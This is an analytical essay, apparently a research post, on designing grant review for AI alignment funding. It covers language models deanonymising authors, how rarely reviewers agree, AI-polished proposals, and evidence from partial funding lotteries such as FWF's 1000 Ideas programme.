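A reviewer who has never read an applicant's work may now be able to use a language model to find out who wrote a proposal. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 correctly named the writers of 55% of about 15,000 confidential peer reviews from a machine learning conference. It also named an author of 46% of new papers about language processing and the account behind 31% of Reddit comments. On recent public texts, the model was right 87% of the time when it put its confidence at 25% or more.

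Its success depended heavily on how much the person had written online. On Reddit, it identified 69% of comments by people who had posted more than 500 times in the same community over the past year, but only 2% of comments by people who had not posted there. It named none of the conference reviewers whose names it did not recognise. Desai and colleagues cite studies from 2025 that also found models could recognise famous authors but struggled with less popular ones.

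Rewording a text with AI only partly hid who wrote it. On a separate set of private reviews, it cut two other models' success rate at identifying the author from about 41% to 15%. On papers, it cut Claude Opus 5.5's rate only from 35% to 31%, perhaps because rewording leaves the ideas in place. An alignment proposal is probably more like a paper than a review in this respect.

Gloire and Mitra (2026), in *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, found that an older model picked a paper's author out of five experts 42% of the time from the title and abstract, compared with 11% for human researchers. Random guessing would score 20%, so the human result is oddly low and probably exaggerates the model's advantage. Junior authors were almost as easy to identify as senior ones, which seems to conflict with Desai's results. But even the junior authors had published something, and the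 correct author was always among the five names, whereas the nurse would not be on such a list.

Tomkins and colleagues cite earlier software that identified 40% to 50% of authors, and 80% of those with at least 100 publications. Automated identification now works more widely. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) linked anonymous posts and interview transcripts to people "with high precision", according to the summary quoted in Schneier on Security's *LLM-Assisted Deanonymization* (2026).

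Alignment writers have also found that language models can sometimes identify who wrote a text. In the comments on *claude knows who you are*, a LessWrong post, Thane Ruthenis, an AI Alignment Awards winner, reported that Claude Opus 4.7 had correctly guessed who wrote a recent comment, though its stated confidence was below 50%. Another commenter had four successes and four failures, and thought the model was mostly recognising topics. A reply to *claude doesn't know who you are* describes a later version that failed to identify the writer of a text when its predecessor had succeeded. These are anecdotes, but they suggest that a regular forum writer shouldn't count on a nameless proposal staying anonymous.

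### Whom imperfect masking helps

Masking can still help if reviewers sometimes work out who the applicant is. Suppose a name familiar to a fund's managers adds half a point to an applicant's score. If the managers recognise 40% of familiar applicants from their masked plans, the average advantage across all familiar applicants falls from 0.5 points to 0.2.

But a manager also learns something from not recognising a plan. In this example, 63% of the unrecognised plans would come from unfamiliar applicants, not much more than the half that the manager would expect anyway. If managers recognised 90% of the familiar applicants, the figure would be 91%, and they could safely assume that an unrecognised plan came from an unfamiliar applicant. Masking therefore works worst in a small community whose members all read each other's posts.

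A fund could make reviewers less likely to recognise applicants by having people from neighbouring fields read proposals first. NIH's board of generalists recognised none of the applicants, while its specialists recognised those behind more than a quarter of the applications. But outsiders may be worse at judging a technical plan, so specialists would still have to read the proposals that got through. The fund should also tell reviewers not to ask a language model who wrote a proposal, though it couldn't easily check whether they complied.

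Masking helps least for someone like the pseudonymous researcher with a distinctive agenda. A manager who has read three years of posts about an unusual theory will recognise a new proposal about it, even without the pseudonym. The researcher's legal name may stay hidden, and being recognised could even help if the manager admires the posts. But a manager who dislikes them won't judge the new plan independently of them. The self-taught experimenter has the same problem. The nurse would get nearly the full benefit of masking because she has published nothing, so neither a manager nor a language model is likely to recognise her.

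## How much a written proposal reveals

A fund that hides applicants' identities requires its reviewers to decide from the text alone. If two competent reviewers often reach opposite verdicts on the same text, hiding identities won't make either verdict more accurate. Applicants can also now have a language model write a fluent plan, so the text may reveal less about its author than it did when researchers gathered most of the evidence on review.

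### How often reviewers agree

In 1981 the sociologists Stephen and Jonathan Cole and the statistician Gary Simon had 150 proposals to the US National Science Foundation (NSF) reviewed a second time. NSF had funded half of them. Each proposal got about four new reviewers, and the researchers counted a decision as reversed if the proposal ranked in the top half of its field with one set of reviewers and the bottom half with the other. About 25% of decisions were reversed, compared with the 50% expected from coin tosses. The researchers concluded that a proposal's fate depended about half on the merits of the proposal and its author, and half on which reviewers it got.

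Harnad (1985), in *Rational Disagreement in Peer Review*, thought this made ordinary disagreement sound like a lottery. The average ratings from the two sets of reviewers correlated at 0.60 to 0.66. If ratings follow a bell curve, 27% to 30% of proposals will then be in the top half with one set of reviewers and the bottom half with the other, so Harnad was right that the reversals were only a more dramatic way of presenting the correlations. Harnad also pointed out that NSF normally funded about two in five new proposals in these fields, not half. But this shouldn't reassure an alignment fund, because the smaller the share of proposals a funder accepts, the more its list of winners depends on who reviewed them.

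NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has twice sent a sample of its submissions to two separate committees. The committees disagreed about 43 of 166 papers (26%) in 2014 and 23% of 882 papers in 2021. Most of their agreement was about papers to reject, and in both years each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. NeurIPS reviewers don't see authors' names, so masking names doesn't eliminate disagreement. The experiments at Cosyne and the judgement conference supported the same conclusion.

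The most pessimistic result comes from Elizabeth Pier and her colleagues, who gave 25 NIH applications to 43 experienced reviewers. *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (Hamilton, 2018) reports that reviewers of the same application disagreed as much as if they had read different ones. Each reviewer gave worse scores to applications in which they had found more weaknesses, but the reviewers did not agree on how bad a score a given number of weaknesses deserved.

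However, NIH had eventually funded all 25 applications, so these reviewers were trying to separate good proposals from very good ones. Across the full range of NIH applications, the average score from about three reviewers has a reliability above 0.6. Pier's team also had only a few reviews of each application, and such a small sample can easily produce an estimate of zero when the true figure is higher.

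In *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations*, Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019) reused the scores from their experiment with invented names, in which about 26 scientists had reviewed each of 48 NIH proposals. The average of three reviewers' overall scores had a reliability of only 0.2, and it would have taken 12 reviewers to reach 0.5. The proposals were better than average, since NIH eventually funded them all, but reviewers saw half of them in an earlier version that NIH had rejected.

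The reviewers agreed most when they rated the investigator. Forscher and colleagues suspect this is because anybody can count publications and past grants. Two reviewers who count the same grants will give similar ratings whether or not those grants predict good work. A fund that masks its applications gives up the rating reviewers agree on most, but some of that agreement may not help the fund predict who will do good work.

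Reviewers agree more often about bad proposals than about good ones. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application was fundable for 81% to 82% of the poorer applications, but only 33% to 35% of the best. Part of that gap arises because two reviewers who reject most applications will often agree on a weak one by chance. Still, the gap fits the NeurIPS and NIH results. Masked review is therefore better used for a first screen that only removes hopeless plans than for ranking the top twenty, which reviewers do badly.

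Discussion doesn't solve the problem, because reviewers persuade others on their own panel but different panels still reach different conclusions. In *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, Carnes and Pier (2017) measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Agreement between individual reviewers was 0.08 before their meetings. After the meetings, agreement within each panel had risen to 0.67, but agreement between panels that had discussed the same applications was slightly below zero.

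### What more reviewers would cost

The simplest remedy is to average more opinions, so that more of the reviewers' individual errors cancel out. If r is the reliability of one reviewer's score, the reliability of the average of n reviewers is

n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) estimated r at between 0.18 and 0.29, using a data set of 134,991 reviews at four Norwegian funders. Suppose an alignment fund has 100 shortlisted plans and money for ten, its reviewers have a reliability of 0.25, and each takes an hour to read a plan. With three reviewers per plan, the reliability of their average score is 0.75 / 1.5, or 0.5. The third column of the table shows how many of the ten winners a second panel of the same size would also pick, assuming that scores follow a bell curve. Two panels choosing at random would share about one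 winner.

| Reviewers per plan | Reliability | Winners in common | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 1.9 | 100 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 3.2 | 300 |
| 6 | 0.67 | 4.4 | 600 |
| 9 | 0.75 | 5.1 | 900 |

The Norwegian funders would have needed between 8 and 14 reviewers per application to reach a reliability of 0.75, a common standard for "good". In the example, nine reviewers would do five and a half months of full-time work between them, and a different nine would still have chosen about half the winners differently. Alignment funders would also struggle to find nine reviewers for each plan. If Hazell's rough estimate is right, nine is between 15% and 30% of all full-time grantmakers in AI safety.

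A fund could cut this time from 900 hours to 420 by getting three opinions on every plan and six more only on the 20 plans closest to the cutoff, where extra opinions could change the decision.

Judging by the Norwegian data, choosing better reviewers is unlikely to be a good substitute for adding more of them. Only 3% of the variation in disagreement came from particular reviewers' habits, such as being unusually strict. Hesselberg and colleagues calculate that removing all differences in strictness would reduce disagreement by about 1.5%. Reviewers chosen for their knowledge of the subject disagreed about 15% more than general panel members, perhaps because they noticed more to argue about or received harder applications. In-depth reviews produced slightly less disagreement. Clearer criteria might also help, though Hesselberg's team expects only small gains.

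Averaging scores also has a drawback for a fund looking for unusual ideas. Opinions of Alex Turner's research were split, so an average would have given it a middling score, and it could have lost to a plan that everybody found acceptable. Harnad argued that some disagreement is healthy in science. A fund that expects its returns to come from a few large successes could use average scores to screen out weak plans, then let one manager champion a plan that divided the others, as the LTFF sometimes did.

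### Whether scores predict results

Reviewers could agree perfectly and still be wrong. Funders can check reviewers' scores against what the research later achieved, but normally only for the proposals they funded. Those proposals have a narrow range of scores, which hides part of any link between scores and results. This problem, called range restriction, also affects studies of hiring tests.

NIH-funded grants cover a much narrower range of scores than NIH applications as a whole. Across all applications, percentile scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, with a standard deviation of about 29 points. The funded grants that Li and Agha studied had an average score of 14.2 and a standard deviation of 10.2, according to *Does peer review choose the best science?*, an annotated version of their paper. Only about 1% of those grants had a score worse than 50.

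Suppose that if NIH funded every applicant, scores would have a linear relationship with later results and a correlation of 0.4. Among grants with scores as close together as those in Li and Agha's sample, the correlation would be about 0.15. Fang and colleagues included only grants with scores of 20 or better, which would lower it to about 0.09. Scores would then explain just under 1% of the variation in results, close to the roughly 1% that Fang's team found. Their finding therefore doesn't show that reviewers are bad at telling applicants apart across the whole pool, but it doesn't show that they are good at it either, since nobody knows what the rejected applicants would have done with the money.

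Conferences offer a way around this problem, because authors usually publish rejected papers somewhere else. Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who had run the 2014 NeurIPS experiment, checked the papers' citations seven years later. Review scores had no correlation with citations among accepted papers, but rejected papers with better scores got more citations. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

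An alignment fund should expect its own scores to be no more reliable, because most plans are harder to judge than a finished machine learning paper, which has results. If one plan averages 3.1 and another 2.9, the fund has almost no reason to believe the first is better. This is why both Pier's and Forscher's teams suggested that funders consider drawing lots among proposals that pass a first screen.

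### When anyone can write a fluent proposal

The EU's Marie Skłodowska-Curie postdoctoral fellowships score proposals out of 100 and set a quality threshold of 70. Bulla and Mikula (2026), in *When AI turns grant evaluation into a lottery*, found that the share of proposals below the threshold fell from about 20% in earlier years to about 5% in the latest round. They attribute this to language models and argue that how well a proposal reads no longer shows how good its science is.

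Munger, in *Jubilee for Dysfunctional Institutions*, notes that the distribution of scores hardly changed between 2018 and 2024, then jumped in 2025. The timing suggests that better language models raised the scores, but a change in who applied could also explain the jump. The number of proposals rose from 10,360 to 17,066 in the same year, according to the European Commission's *MSCA Postdoctoral Fellowships 2025 receives record number of 17,066 proposals* (2025). If the new applicants were stronger than usual, scores would have risen even without AI.

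The 70-point threshold also matters less than it seems to, because a proposal that AI lifted from 65 to 75 would still not win. Only 9.6% of applicants won a fellowship, and some with 97 points did not, according to Science|Business' *“Coin toss” competition for prestigious EU grants leaves many excellent projects unfunded*. The more serious problem is that scores are crowded at the top, where one reviewer's mood can decide whether a proposal gets a 96 or a 98.

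Reviewers also have more to read. Applications to 12 funders around the world rose by an average of 57% between 2022 and 2025, according to Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’*. Unless those funders found more reviewers, each proposal now gets about a third less attention.

Reviewers can't easily tell how much ability lies behind a polished proposal. Four scientists rated 32 one-page plans for physics projects without knowing who had written them, and scored those written by language models about as highly as those written by human researchers. Two AI reviewers scored the AI-written plans about one point higher than the human-written ones. A fund that uses a language model to screen proposals first might therefore favour applicants who used one to write theirs.

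AI may also be affecting the ideas in proposals. *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals* (Times Higher Education, 2026) describes an analysis of 5,700 confidential US grant proposals and 131,000 published awards, which linked the use of language models to more generic ideas that often resembled earlier projects. That would be bad for a fund hoping for new approaches to alignment, though an expert reader may still be able to recognize a generic plan when it is well written.

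Online job markets have more experience with this problem. In *Making Talk Cheap* (2025), the economists Anaïs Galdin and Jesse Silbert studied applications on Freelancer.com, where clients hire people for short projects. Before language models arrived, clients would pay considerably more to hire someone whose application addressed the specific job. Afterwards they would not, presumably because anyone could produce such an application in seconds. Using a model of the market, Galdin and Silbert estimated that if written applications revealed nothing about ability, clients would hire the most able fifth of workers 19% less often than before and the least able fifth 14% more often.

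But writing help doesn't always hide ability. Emma Wiles, Zanele Munyikwa and John Horton ran an experiment with nearly half a million jobseekers on another online labour market, and gave some of them software that corrected the English in their CVs. Those people were 8% more likely to find work, and the employers who hired them seemed no less satisfied. Correcting someone's grammar probably makes it easier to see what they can do, though writing the whole application for them makes it harder.

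Both effects matter for unknown alignment researchers. Suppose 1,000 people apply to a fund and 100 of them would do strong work. Without AI, 60 of the strong applicants and 180 of the others write a clear plan. If a grantmaker reads only the clear plans, one in four comes from a strong applicant, but the grantmaker misses the 40 strong applicants who write badly. With AI, 95 of the strong applicants and 810 of the others write a clear plan. The grantmaker then misses only five strong applicants, but only about one in ten clear plans comes from a strong applicant, which is hardly better than choosing at random from all 1,000.

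The nurse could easily be one of the 35 strong people who benefit. She may have a good idea but not know how researchers write, and a language model can fix her writing in an afternoon. The people who use AI this way do seem to need it. SwissCore's *Impact of the use of LLMs in proposal writing* reports that the main users are small, less productive firms, and that use is more common in countries where fewer people speak English well. The quality of their proposals was not significantly lower.

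But the nurse now also competes with 810 applicants whose plans read as well as hers. If the grantmaker responds by relying more on CVs and references, she could end up worse off. Masking prevents this, but it leaves the grantmaker with 905 clear plans and little basis for choosing between them. As in the model with two scores, a less informative proposal strengthens the case for looking at an applicant's past work.

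An AI detector such as the one Lightcone Commons uses can't separate applicants who used a language model to explain their own ideas from those who also got their ideas from it. It would flag a nurse who only needed help with the writing along with someone who asked the model for the idea too. A fund has to ask applicants about their plans to find out whether they understand them.

### How two conferences responded

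AI tools have made it much easier for people to write papers that solve important problems without understanding them. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, describes its rules for 2027 in *Explaining the New Policies*. Its committee of 99 researchers limited each author to five submissions and made every submission public, with its authors' names. Authors and reviewers may both use language models but should disclose how.

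Each STOC submission also needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which at least one author explains the work. The *Author Video Instructions* require the presenter to be visible and forbid an AI-generated presentation. The organisers don't publish the videos, and they treat a paper without one as withdrawn.

The conference had begun hiding authors' names only in 2023. The committee gave three reasons for showing them again: authors should be willing to stand behind their work, reviewers without a conflict of interest are easier to find when names are known, and the other new rules would be hard to combine with anonymity. The committee didn't argue that names help reviewers recognise good work, so the change doesn't contradict the Cosyne results. It shows that a field can drop masking for practical reasons when it wants evidence that authors understand what they have submitted.

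Lance Fortnow, a computer scientist who never liked double-blind review, welcomed the return of names but worried about the videos. In Computational Complexity's *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026), he warned that they could hurt non-native English speakers and strengthen unconscious biases. STOC had promised in its call for papers that the written submission would remain the main thing under review, but its later instructions let reviewers reject a paper solely for a poor talk. An author with a strong accent and a correct proof could therefore lose to a better speaker. Students at Cosyne seem to have lost points in much the same way.

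STOC submissions roughly doubled despite the rules, from about 800 in each of the previous two years to 1,665 on the public list for 2027. STOC had expected 1,200 to 1,600. There might have been more submissions without the limit. Authors won't hear the decisions until February 2027, so it is too early to judge whether the videos help.

ICLR, a large machine learning conference, had a larger surge in submissions, from about 20,000 for 2026 to 60,000 for 2027, and kept names hidden from reviewers. It still reveals every paper's author names after the review, even if the paper is rejected, so that nobody can waste reviewers' time anonymously. For 2027 it also limits authors to one submission that lists nobody qualified to serve as a reviewer, which in practice mostly affects newcomers.

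About 20% of ICLR's 2026 submissions were of this kind. The organisers rejected a quarter of them without a full review and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers with an author on the programme committee. Lack of standing was therefore a warning sign, but the organisers also described many of these submissions as excellent, so rejecting them all would have meant losing good papers.

An alignment fund could copy ICLR's rule by accepting only one plan per round from anyone it doesn't know. The limit wouldn't affect the nurse, who has only one idea, but it would stop somebody from sending in thirty generated plans under one name. To stop someone from using thirty invented names, the fund's administrator would also have to check identities without passing them on to the reviewers.

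The STOC video suits a grant application better than a paper. A proof can be correct even if its author can't explain it, but an alignment researcher who doesn't understand the plan won't know what to do when the first experiment fails. A live conversation would be a better check, because an applicant can read a generated script to a camera but will find it harder to fake answers to follow-up questions. The fund could score the plans without names, then hold a 20-minute call with each of the best 50 applicants and ask what they would do if their main assumption turned out to be false. The calls would take about 17 hours. The managers would hear accents and see faces, but only after recording their scores for the plans.

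## What partial lotteries have changed

Even after the calls, a fund may have more good plans than it has money for, and its reviewers can't rank them reliably. It could rank them anyway or draw lots.

### The argument for drawing lots

In 2016, Ferric Fang and Arturo Casadevall, whose analysis had found that NIH scores predicted productivity poorly, proposed a "modified lottery" in which reviewers would identify the proposals with merit and a random draw would select the winners from among them. If reviewers can identify good proposals but can't reliably rank them, ranking takes time and adds little information. It also leaves room for bias, because reviewers have to choose between plans that look equally good. Managers at the Austrian Science Fund suspected that such choices might depend on the applicant's communication skills, the time of day or how tired the reviewers were, according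 to Bendiscioli, Firpo and colleagues in *Research funder's handbook*.

The argument for a lottery can hold even if scores partly predict quality. If a fund can afford a quarter of its fundable plans, and scores within that group have a correlation of 0.2 with the quality of the later work, choosing the top quarter would produce work about 0.25 standard deviations better than choosing at random. At a correlation of 0.1, the gain would be 0.13. The fund has to decide whether the gain is worth the reviewers' time and the risk that they will favour familiar names.

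In 2019 Kevin Gross and Carl Bergstrom modelled a funding competition as a contest in which every applicant spends effort and only the winners get anything back. If every applicant spends another week polishing a proposal, the ranking hardly changes, but everyone loses a week of research. When there are few awards, the model implies that the lost research can be worth about as much as the research the funder pays for. For example, if 100 applicants each spend three weeks on a proposal for one of ten six-month grants, they use up nearly six years of work competing for five years of funded research.

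A partial lottery should reduce this waste because polishing a proposal beyond the threshold does not improve its chances. Gross and Bergstrom thought that funding people for their past success could also reduce it, but that would not help the nurse.

Applicants don't seem to have behaved as the model predicts. New Zealand's Health Research Council has drawn lots for its Explorer Grants since 2013, and 75% of the applicants who answered a survey said the lottery had not changed how long they spent on their proposals. They still had to get past the reviewers, and they couldn't know in advance exactly how good a proposal had to be. Alignment funders also have less wasted effort to eliminate, at least when they start with a form as short as Coefficient's 300-word one.

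Another objection is that a plain draw can pass over a clearly better plan. If three managers score one plan 4, 4 and 5 and another 3, 3 and 3, both might clear the threshold, and the draw might fund only the second. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) treats this as a flaw in the method most funders use, which gives every proposal above the threshold the same chance.

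The Swiss National Science Foundation avoids the problem by drawing lots only to break ties. In a 2019 trial with postdoctoral fellowships, 4% of the proposals went into a draw. The foundation has since adopted a statistical method for identifying proposals too close to separate. Limiting the draw to ties is fairer to the best proposals, but reviewers still have to rank everything first, so it saves little of their time.

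### One draw from start to finish

The Austrian Science Fund (FWF) launched its 1000 Ideas programme in 2019 to support research too speculative for its ordinary grants. The programme combines masking with a lottery and is the closest existing model for an alignment fund that wants to do both.

The first call brought in 401 applications. Each included a project description of up to seven pages that did not reveal the applicant's name, institution, sex or career stage. FWF staff could see who had applied, and they rejected 95 on formal grounds. Two members of the FWF's board of Austrian researchers then scored each of the remaining 306. They considered whether the idea could transform its field, whether the approach suited the idea, and what the applicants might learn if the project failed.

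The board passed 122 proposals to an international jury of 20 experts. The jury judged 43 worth funding and chose 12 outright. A computer program then picked 12 of the other 31 at random during a board meeting. Board members watched the draw on a screen that showed only the proposals' numbers and titles. They learned the applicants' names after approving the list.

Only 31 of the 306 proposals went into the draw, where each had a 39% chance of winning. Reviewers had rejected 263 and chosen 12 winners themselves. Jury members could also use a "golden ticket" to fund a proposal that the others didn't support, though nobody used one in the first two rounds.

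The FWF doesn't tell winners whether the jury or the draw chose them, so that nobody can look down on the lottery winners. Applicants who lose in the draw may apply again with the same idea in the next call, and since 2022 they have received about half a page of feedback. Other rejected applicants get no feedback and can't apply with the same idea in the next call.

### What the evaluation found

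By 2025 the FWF had held five calls and funded 107 of 1,135 applications (9%), with yearly rates between 8% and 13%. *Process and Impact Evaluation of FWF's 1000 Ideas program* (Vingre, Machado and colleagues, 2026) also gives an overall rate of 7.5%, perhaps because that figure includes applications that staff rejected on formal grounds. The FWF commissioned the evaluation from Technopolis, a consultancy, which surveyed applicants, analysed their publications and interviewed 15 people.

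One of its main conclusions is that the lottery made past citations matter less and unconventional research matter more. The table shows the percentage-point change in an applicant's chance of funding if they scored one standard deviation higher on a given measure. "Disruption" is the extent to which later papers cite someone's work instead of the earlier work it built on.

| Applicant's past publications | Outside the draw | In the draw |
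|---|---|---|
| Citations | −0.2 | −15.8 |
| Unusual mix of fields | −2.0 | +10.5 |
| Disruption | −0.4 | +52.6 |

A fair draw ignores publications, so the lottery can't have caused the 53-percentage-point advantage for disruptive researchers or the 16-point penalty for well-cited ones in the right-hand column. These figures must come from luck or gaps in the data, which is unsurprising when so few proposals reached the draw. The lottery also didn't weaken a link between citations and funding, because there was almost no such link outside the draw either.

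Reviewers were slightly less likely to fund people who had combined unusual fields, and a draw removes that disadvantage for anyone who reaches it. But the lottery doesn't seem to have led the programme to fund riskier ideas than the jury chose. In the survey, 57% of the 30 respondents whom the jury chose outright strongly agreed that their idea was risky, compared with 46% of the 39 whose proposals went into the draw. With groups this small, the difference could easily be due to chance.

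Vingre and colleagues also found that the results of 1000 Ideas projects varied more than those of the FWF's ordinary grants, as one would hope if the programme takes bigger risks. They measured how far citations of researchers' later papers differed from a statistical model's predictions. The standard deviation was 3.01 for people with 1000 Ideas grants and 2.45 for people with ordinary ones. However, it was also higher for rejected 1000 Ideas applicants (2.97) than for rejected applicants for ordinary grants (2.52). Most of the extra variation therefore seems to come from who applies to 1000 Ideas, rather than from the money or the lottery.

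Vingre, the evaluation's lead author, summarises it in *Funding high-risk research* and reports that around a quarter of projects missed their original aims. The evaluation's own figure is 21%, but 45% of respondents were still working on their projects. Of the 31 for whom the question applied, 12 (39%) reported a failure. That is a respectable rate for a programme that asks applicants to have "the courage to fail". Many said they learned something useful from the failure, though anyone hoping for another grant has a reason to say so.

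The rest of the evaluation has similar limits. Many projects are recent, so their papers have had little time to accumulate citations. Only 29% of rejected applicants answered the survey, compared with 62% of winners. Estimates of the projects' later funding range from €6.2 million in the survey to €47.5 million in a reporting database. Winners' later papers drew on a somewhat more unusual mix of fields than those of rejected applicants (by about a sixth of a standard deviation) but had no clear advantage in citations. That comparison includes everyone the reviewers rejected. Comparing the draw's winners with its losers would have been much fairer, but too few applicants entered it.

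### Masking or chance

The FWF introduced masking and the lottery together, and it masked every proposal, including those the jury chose outright. Nobody can tell from the programme how much masking changed, because there was no unmasked round to compare. To separate the effects of masking and the lottery, the FWF would have had to show some reviewers the applicants' names and put the same proposals through both a ranking and a draw.

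Outside the draw, reviewers were no more likely to fund well-cited applicants than others. One might expect this if reviewers couldn't see who was well cited, but without an unmasked comparison it is weak evidence that masking worked, because they could have seen the names and ignored them.

The evaluators could compare applicants' opinions of the two methods. Masking was acceptable to 97% of winners and 85% of rejected applicants, while the lottery was acceptable to 81% and 57%. About half of each group associated the lottery with a higher risk of funding weak projects, compared with only about one in eight for masking. All the postdoctoral researchers interviewed thought masking had helped them. But everyone interviewed about their own project had won a grant, so the interviews left out people whom masking had hurt.

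Masking was probably weakest at the first screening, where it mattered most because reviewers removed 184 of the 306 proposals in the first call. These reviewers were Austrian researchers, who are more likely than the international jury to recognise an Austrian applicant. One reviewer tried to guess who wrote two proposals and got one right. The jury had a rule against looking applicants up, but its chair worried about the board. Vingre and colleagues recommend giving the first screening to trained staff or international reviewers. The FWF has replied that it is looking into a larger international pool. It will also set criteria in advance for when to use the lottery.

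The programme can ignore applicants' records partly because it has already checked their credentials. An applicant needs academic qualifications and at least a half-time post at an Austrian research institution. Of the 246 rejected applicants who described their career stage, one had not finished a doctorate, and about four in five called themselves established or leading researchers. The nurse and the self-taught experimenter could not have applied. An alignment fund that admitted them to a masked lottery would be trying something the Austrian programme hasn't tested.

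### Who applies when a funder draws lots

The British Academy has tried a lottery on a larger scale. Since 2022 its fellows have judged which applications for its Small Research Grants, worth up to £10,000, are good enough to fund, and the Academy has then chosen among those at random. Its *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) reports that applications rose by about 70%, from around 600 per round to over 1,100 in the latest. About 60% clear the quality threshold. In the 2025–26 round, the Academy made 244 awards from more than 1,200 applications, so an applicant who cleared the threshold had roughly a one in three chance.

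The lottery itself probably caused much of the increase. Thomas, Barnett and Emond (2025), in *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change*, used the academy's postdoctoral and mid-career fellowships as a comparison and found that the switch brought in about 500 more applicants a year. Emond works for the academy. The Swiss foundation saw no increase, but it used chance only for the few proposals its panels couldn't separate. A lottery may attract more people when it decides most of the awards.

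The academy also reports more diverse winners. Researchers of Asian heritage won 11% of awards before the change and 17% after it, but their share of applications rose by the same amount, from 13% to 19%. Black researchers' shares also rose together, from 3% to 4% of applications and from 2% to 3% of awards. So the lottery seems to have changed who applied much more than how well each group's applications did. That is still useful for a fund that wants applications from people it doesn't know.

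More than 40 of the winners were independent researchers. The British Academy's *BA/Leverhulme Small Research Grants Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) restricts the grants to people with a doctorate or equivalent experience, such as an established post, so "independent" here generally means a qualified researcher without an institution.

The academy wanted to reduce its assessors' workload, but they now have nearly twice as many applications to screen. An alignment fund would have the same problem, with far fewer people to screen applications.

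A lottery also depends on what its threshold measures. In 2022 the Templeton World Charity Foundation used one to award $2.5 million for research on consciousness. According to two of its staff, reviewers scored 50 proposals without knowing who had written them (Potgeiter and Cooper, 2022, *Why We Decided to Pick $2.5 Million of Grants*). The foundation dropped those below the median score and drew the winners from the remaining 27, literally out of a hat. It had told applicants about the draw in advance, hoping they would propose bolder ideas.

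Cutting at the median puts about half the proposals in the lottery, however good or bad they are. If only ten of the 50 had been worth funding, at least 17 of the 27 in the lottery would have been weak. Potgeiter and Cooper thought the new process seemed effective, but gave no results from the research. An alignment fund would do better to set a fixed standard and keep some of its money if too few proposals met it.

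### What happened to lottery winners in New Zealand

The Explorer Grants leave more to chance than the Austrian programme. Three reviewers read each masked proposal, which is fundable if all three agree that it could transform its field and at least two think the work is viable. The reviewers don't rank the proposals or choose any winners. Staff give each fundable proposal a random number, then fund them in ascending order until the money runs out. In 2021 the council funded 15 of 65 applications, at NZ$150,000 each.

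Because a partial lottery picks winners at random from the fundable applicants, comparing winners with losers shows the effect of the funding. Barnett, Blakely and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, followed 88 researchers for an average of nearly four years. Winners published 5% fewer papers than losers and received 6% more citations. The study was small, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 33% fewer papers to 39% more, and from 21% fewer citations to 43% more.

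This doesn't show whether a lottery chooses better research than a ranking, since no reviewers ranked the proposals. It also doesn't show that small grants are useless. The grants covered only the direct costs of research, and the researchers' institutions paid for everything else, so applicants who lost may have been able to carry on with other work. An alignment grant often pays a researcher's living costs, and an applicant who loses may have to give up research. The effect of alignment grants would probably be larger, but no one has measured it.

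### What a draw would save an alignment fund

If a fund had 40 fundable plans and enough money for ten, ranking them by having three more people spend an hour on each plan would take 120 hours. A lottery would save that time, but the fund would still have to vet the winners. At Habryka's estimate of 5 to 10 hours per stranger, vetting ten winners would take 50 to 100 hours with either method.

Vetting all 40 would take 200 to 400 hours, so the fund should draw first and vet only the winners. If a winner proved unsuitable, the money would go to the next plan drawn. Managers could still act on their preferences at this stage by finding fault with every stranger, so they should have to give specific reasons in writing, as Hubble's reviewers do.

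Harmful projects are a bigger obstacle. One member of the FWF's board told the evaluators that the programme funds an idea "despite it being risky", because the payoff is big. The main risk in that programme is that a project fails and wastes the money, but an alignment project could also speed up dangerous work. If 95% of the plans in a draw would each do one unit of good and the other 5% would each do 20 units of harm, the average grant would do slightly more harm than good (0.95 − 1 = −0.05).

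Ranking would keep out harmful plans only if reviewers could recognise them, and in that case they should remove those plans before the draw. Any manager who thinks a plan could do serious harm should be able to keep it out of the draw until the others have answered the objection. An average score isn't enough, because two scores of +5 would outweigh a −2 from the one manager who had spotted the danger.

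A lottery could also miss an exceptional plan. If one of the 40 plans is worth 100 and the others are worth 1 each, a draw for ten grants includes the exceptional plan a quarter of the time, so the ten grants are worth about 35 on average. If reviewers would rank that plan in their top ten half the time, the ten grants chosen by ranking are worth about 60 on average. But if reviewers disagree about the plan so much that it reaches the top ten only a tenth of the time, that average falls to about 20.

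So the choice depends on whether reviewers are better than chance at spotting the exceptional plan, which is a different skill from scoring ordinary ones sensibly. Evidence from NIH's heart institute and NeurIPS suggests they aren't much better. A fund that disagrees could copy the Austrian programme, with managers choosing five plans outright and drawing five of the other 35 by lot. If the managers had a 30% chance of choosing the exceptional plan themselves, its overall chance of funding would be 40%.

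Lotteries also favor people who submit more plans. Someone with four plans in a draw that funds one in four has a 68% chance of winning at least once, so limiting each person to one plan would matter even more than it does with ranking.

A draw would clearly help the nurse if her ten pages were good enough to enter it, because she would have the same chance as a professor. The self-taught experimenter might do worse, because three years of good experiments would not count in a masked draw.

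These considerations favour a small lottery over a general one. A fund could set aside $400,000 for ten grants of $40,000 to people none of its managers know, and draw the winners from the plans that pass a masked reading and a check for possible harm. For a $4 million grant, even a barely detectable difference in quality justifies a lot of reviewers' time, and a draw would save little by comparison.

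### Why trials of lotteries are weak

Funders could test whether lotteries choose worse research by using a lottery for some proposals and a panel for others. *Where next for partial randomisation of research funding?* (Stafford, Rombach and colleagues, 2023) calculates what this would take in a large British health research programme. To have a 90% chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations, the programme would need 264 funded projects, half chosen by each method. With a 20% success rate, that means 1,320 applications. If 180 suitable applications arrived each year, awarding the grants would take more than seven years. Measuring the benefits to patients would take at least another ten.

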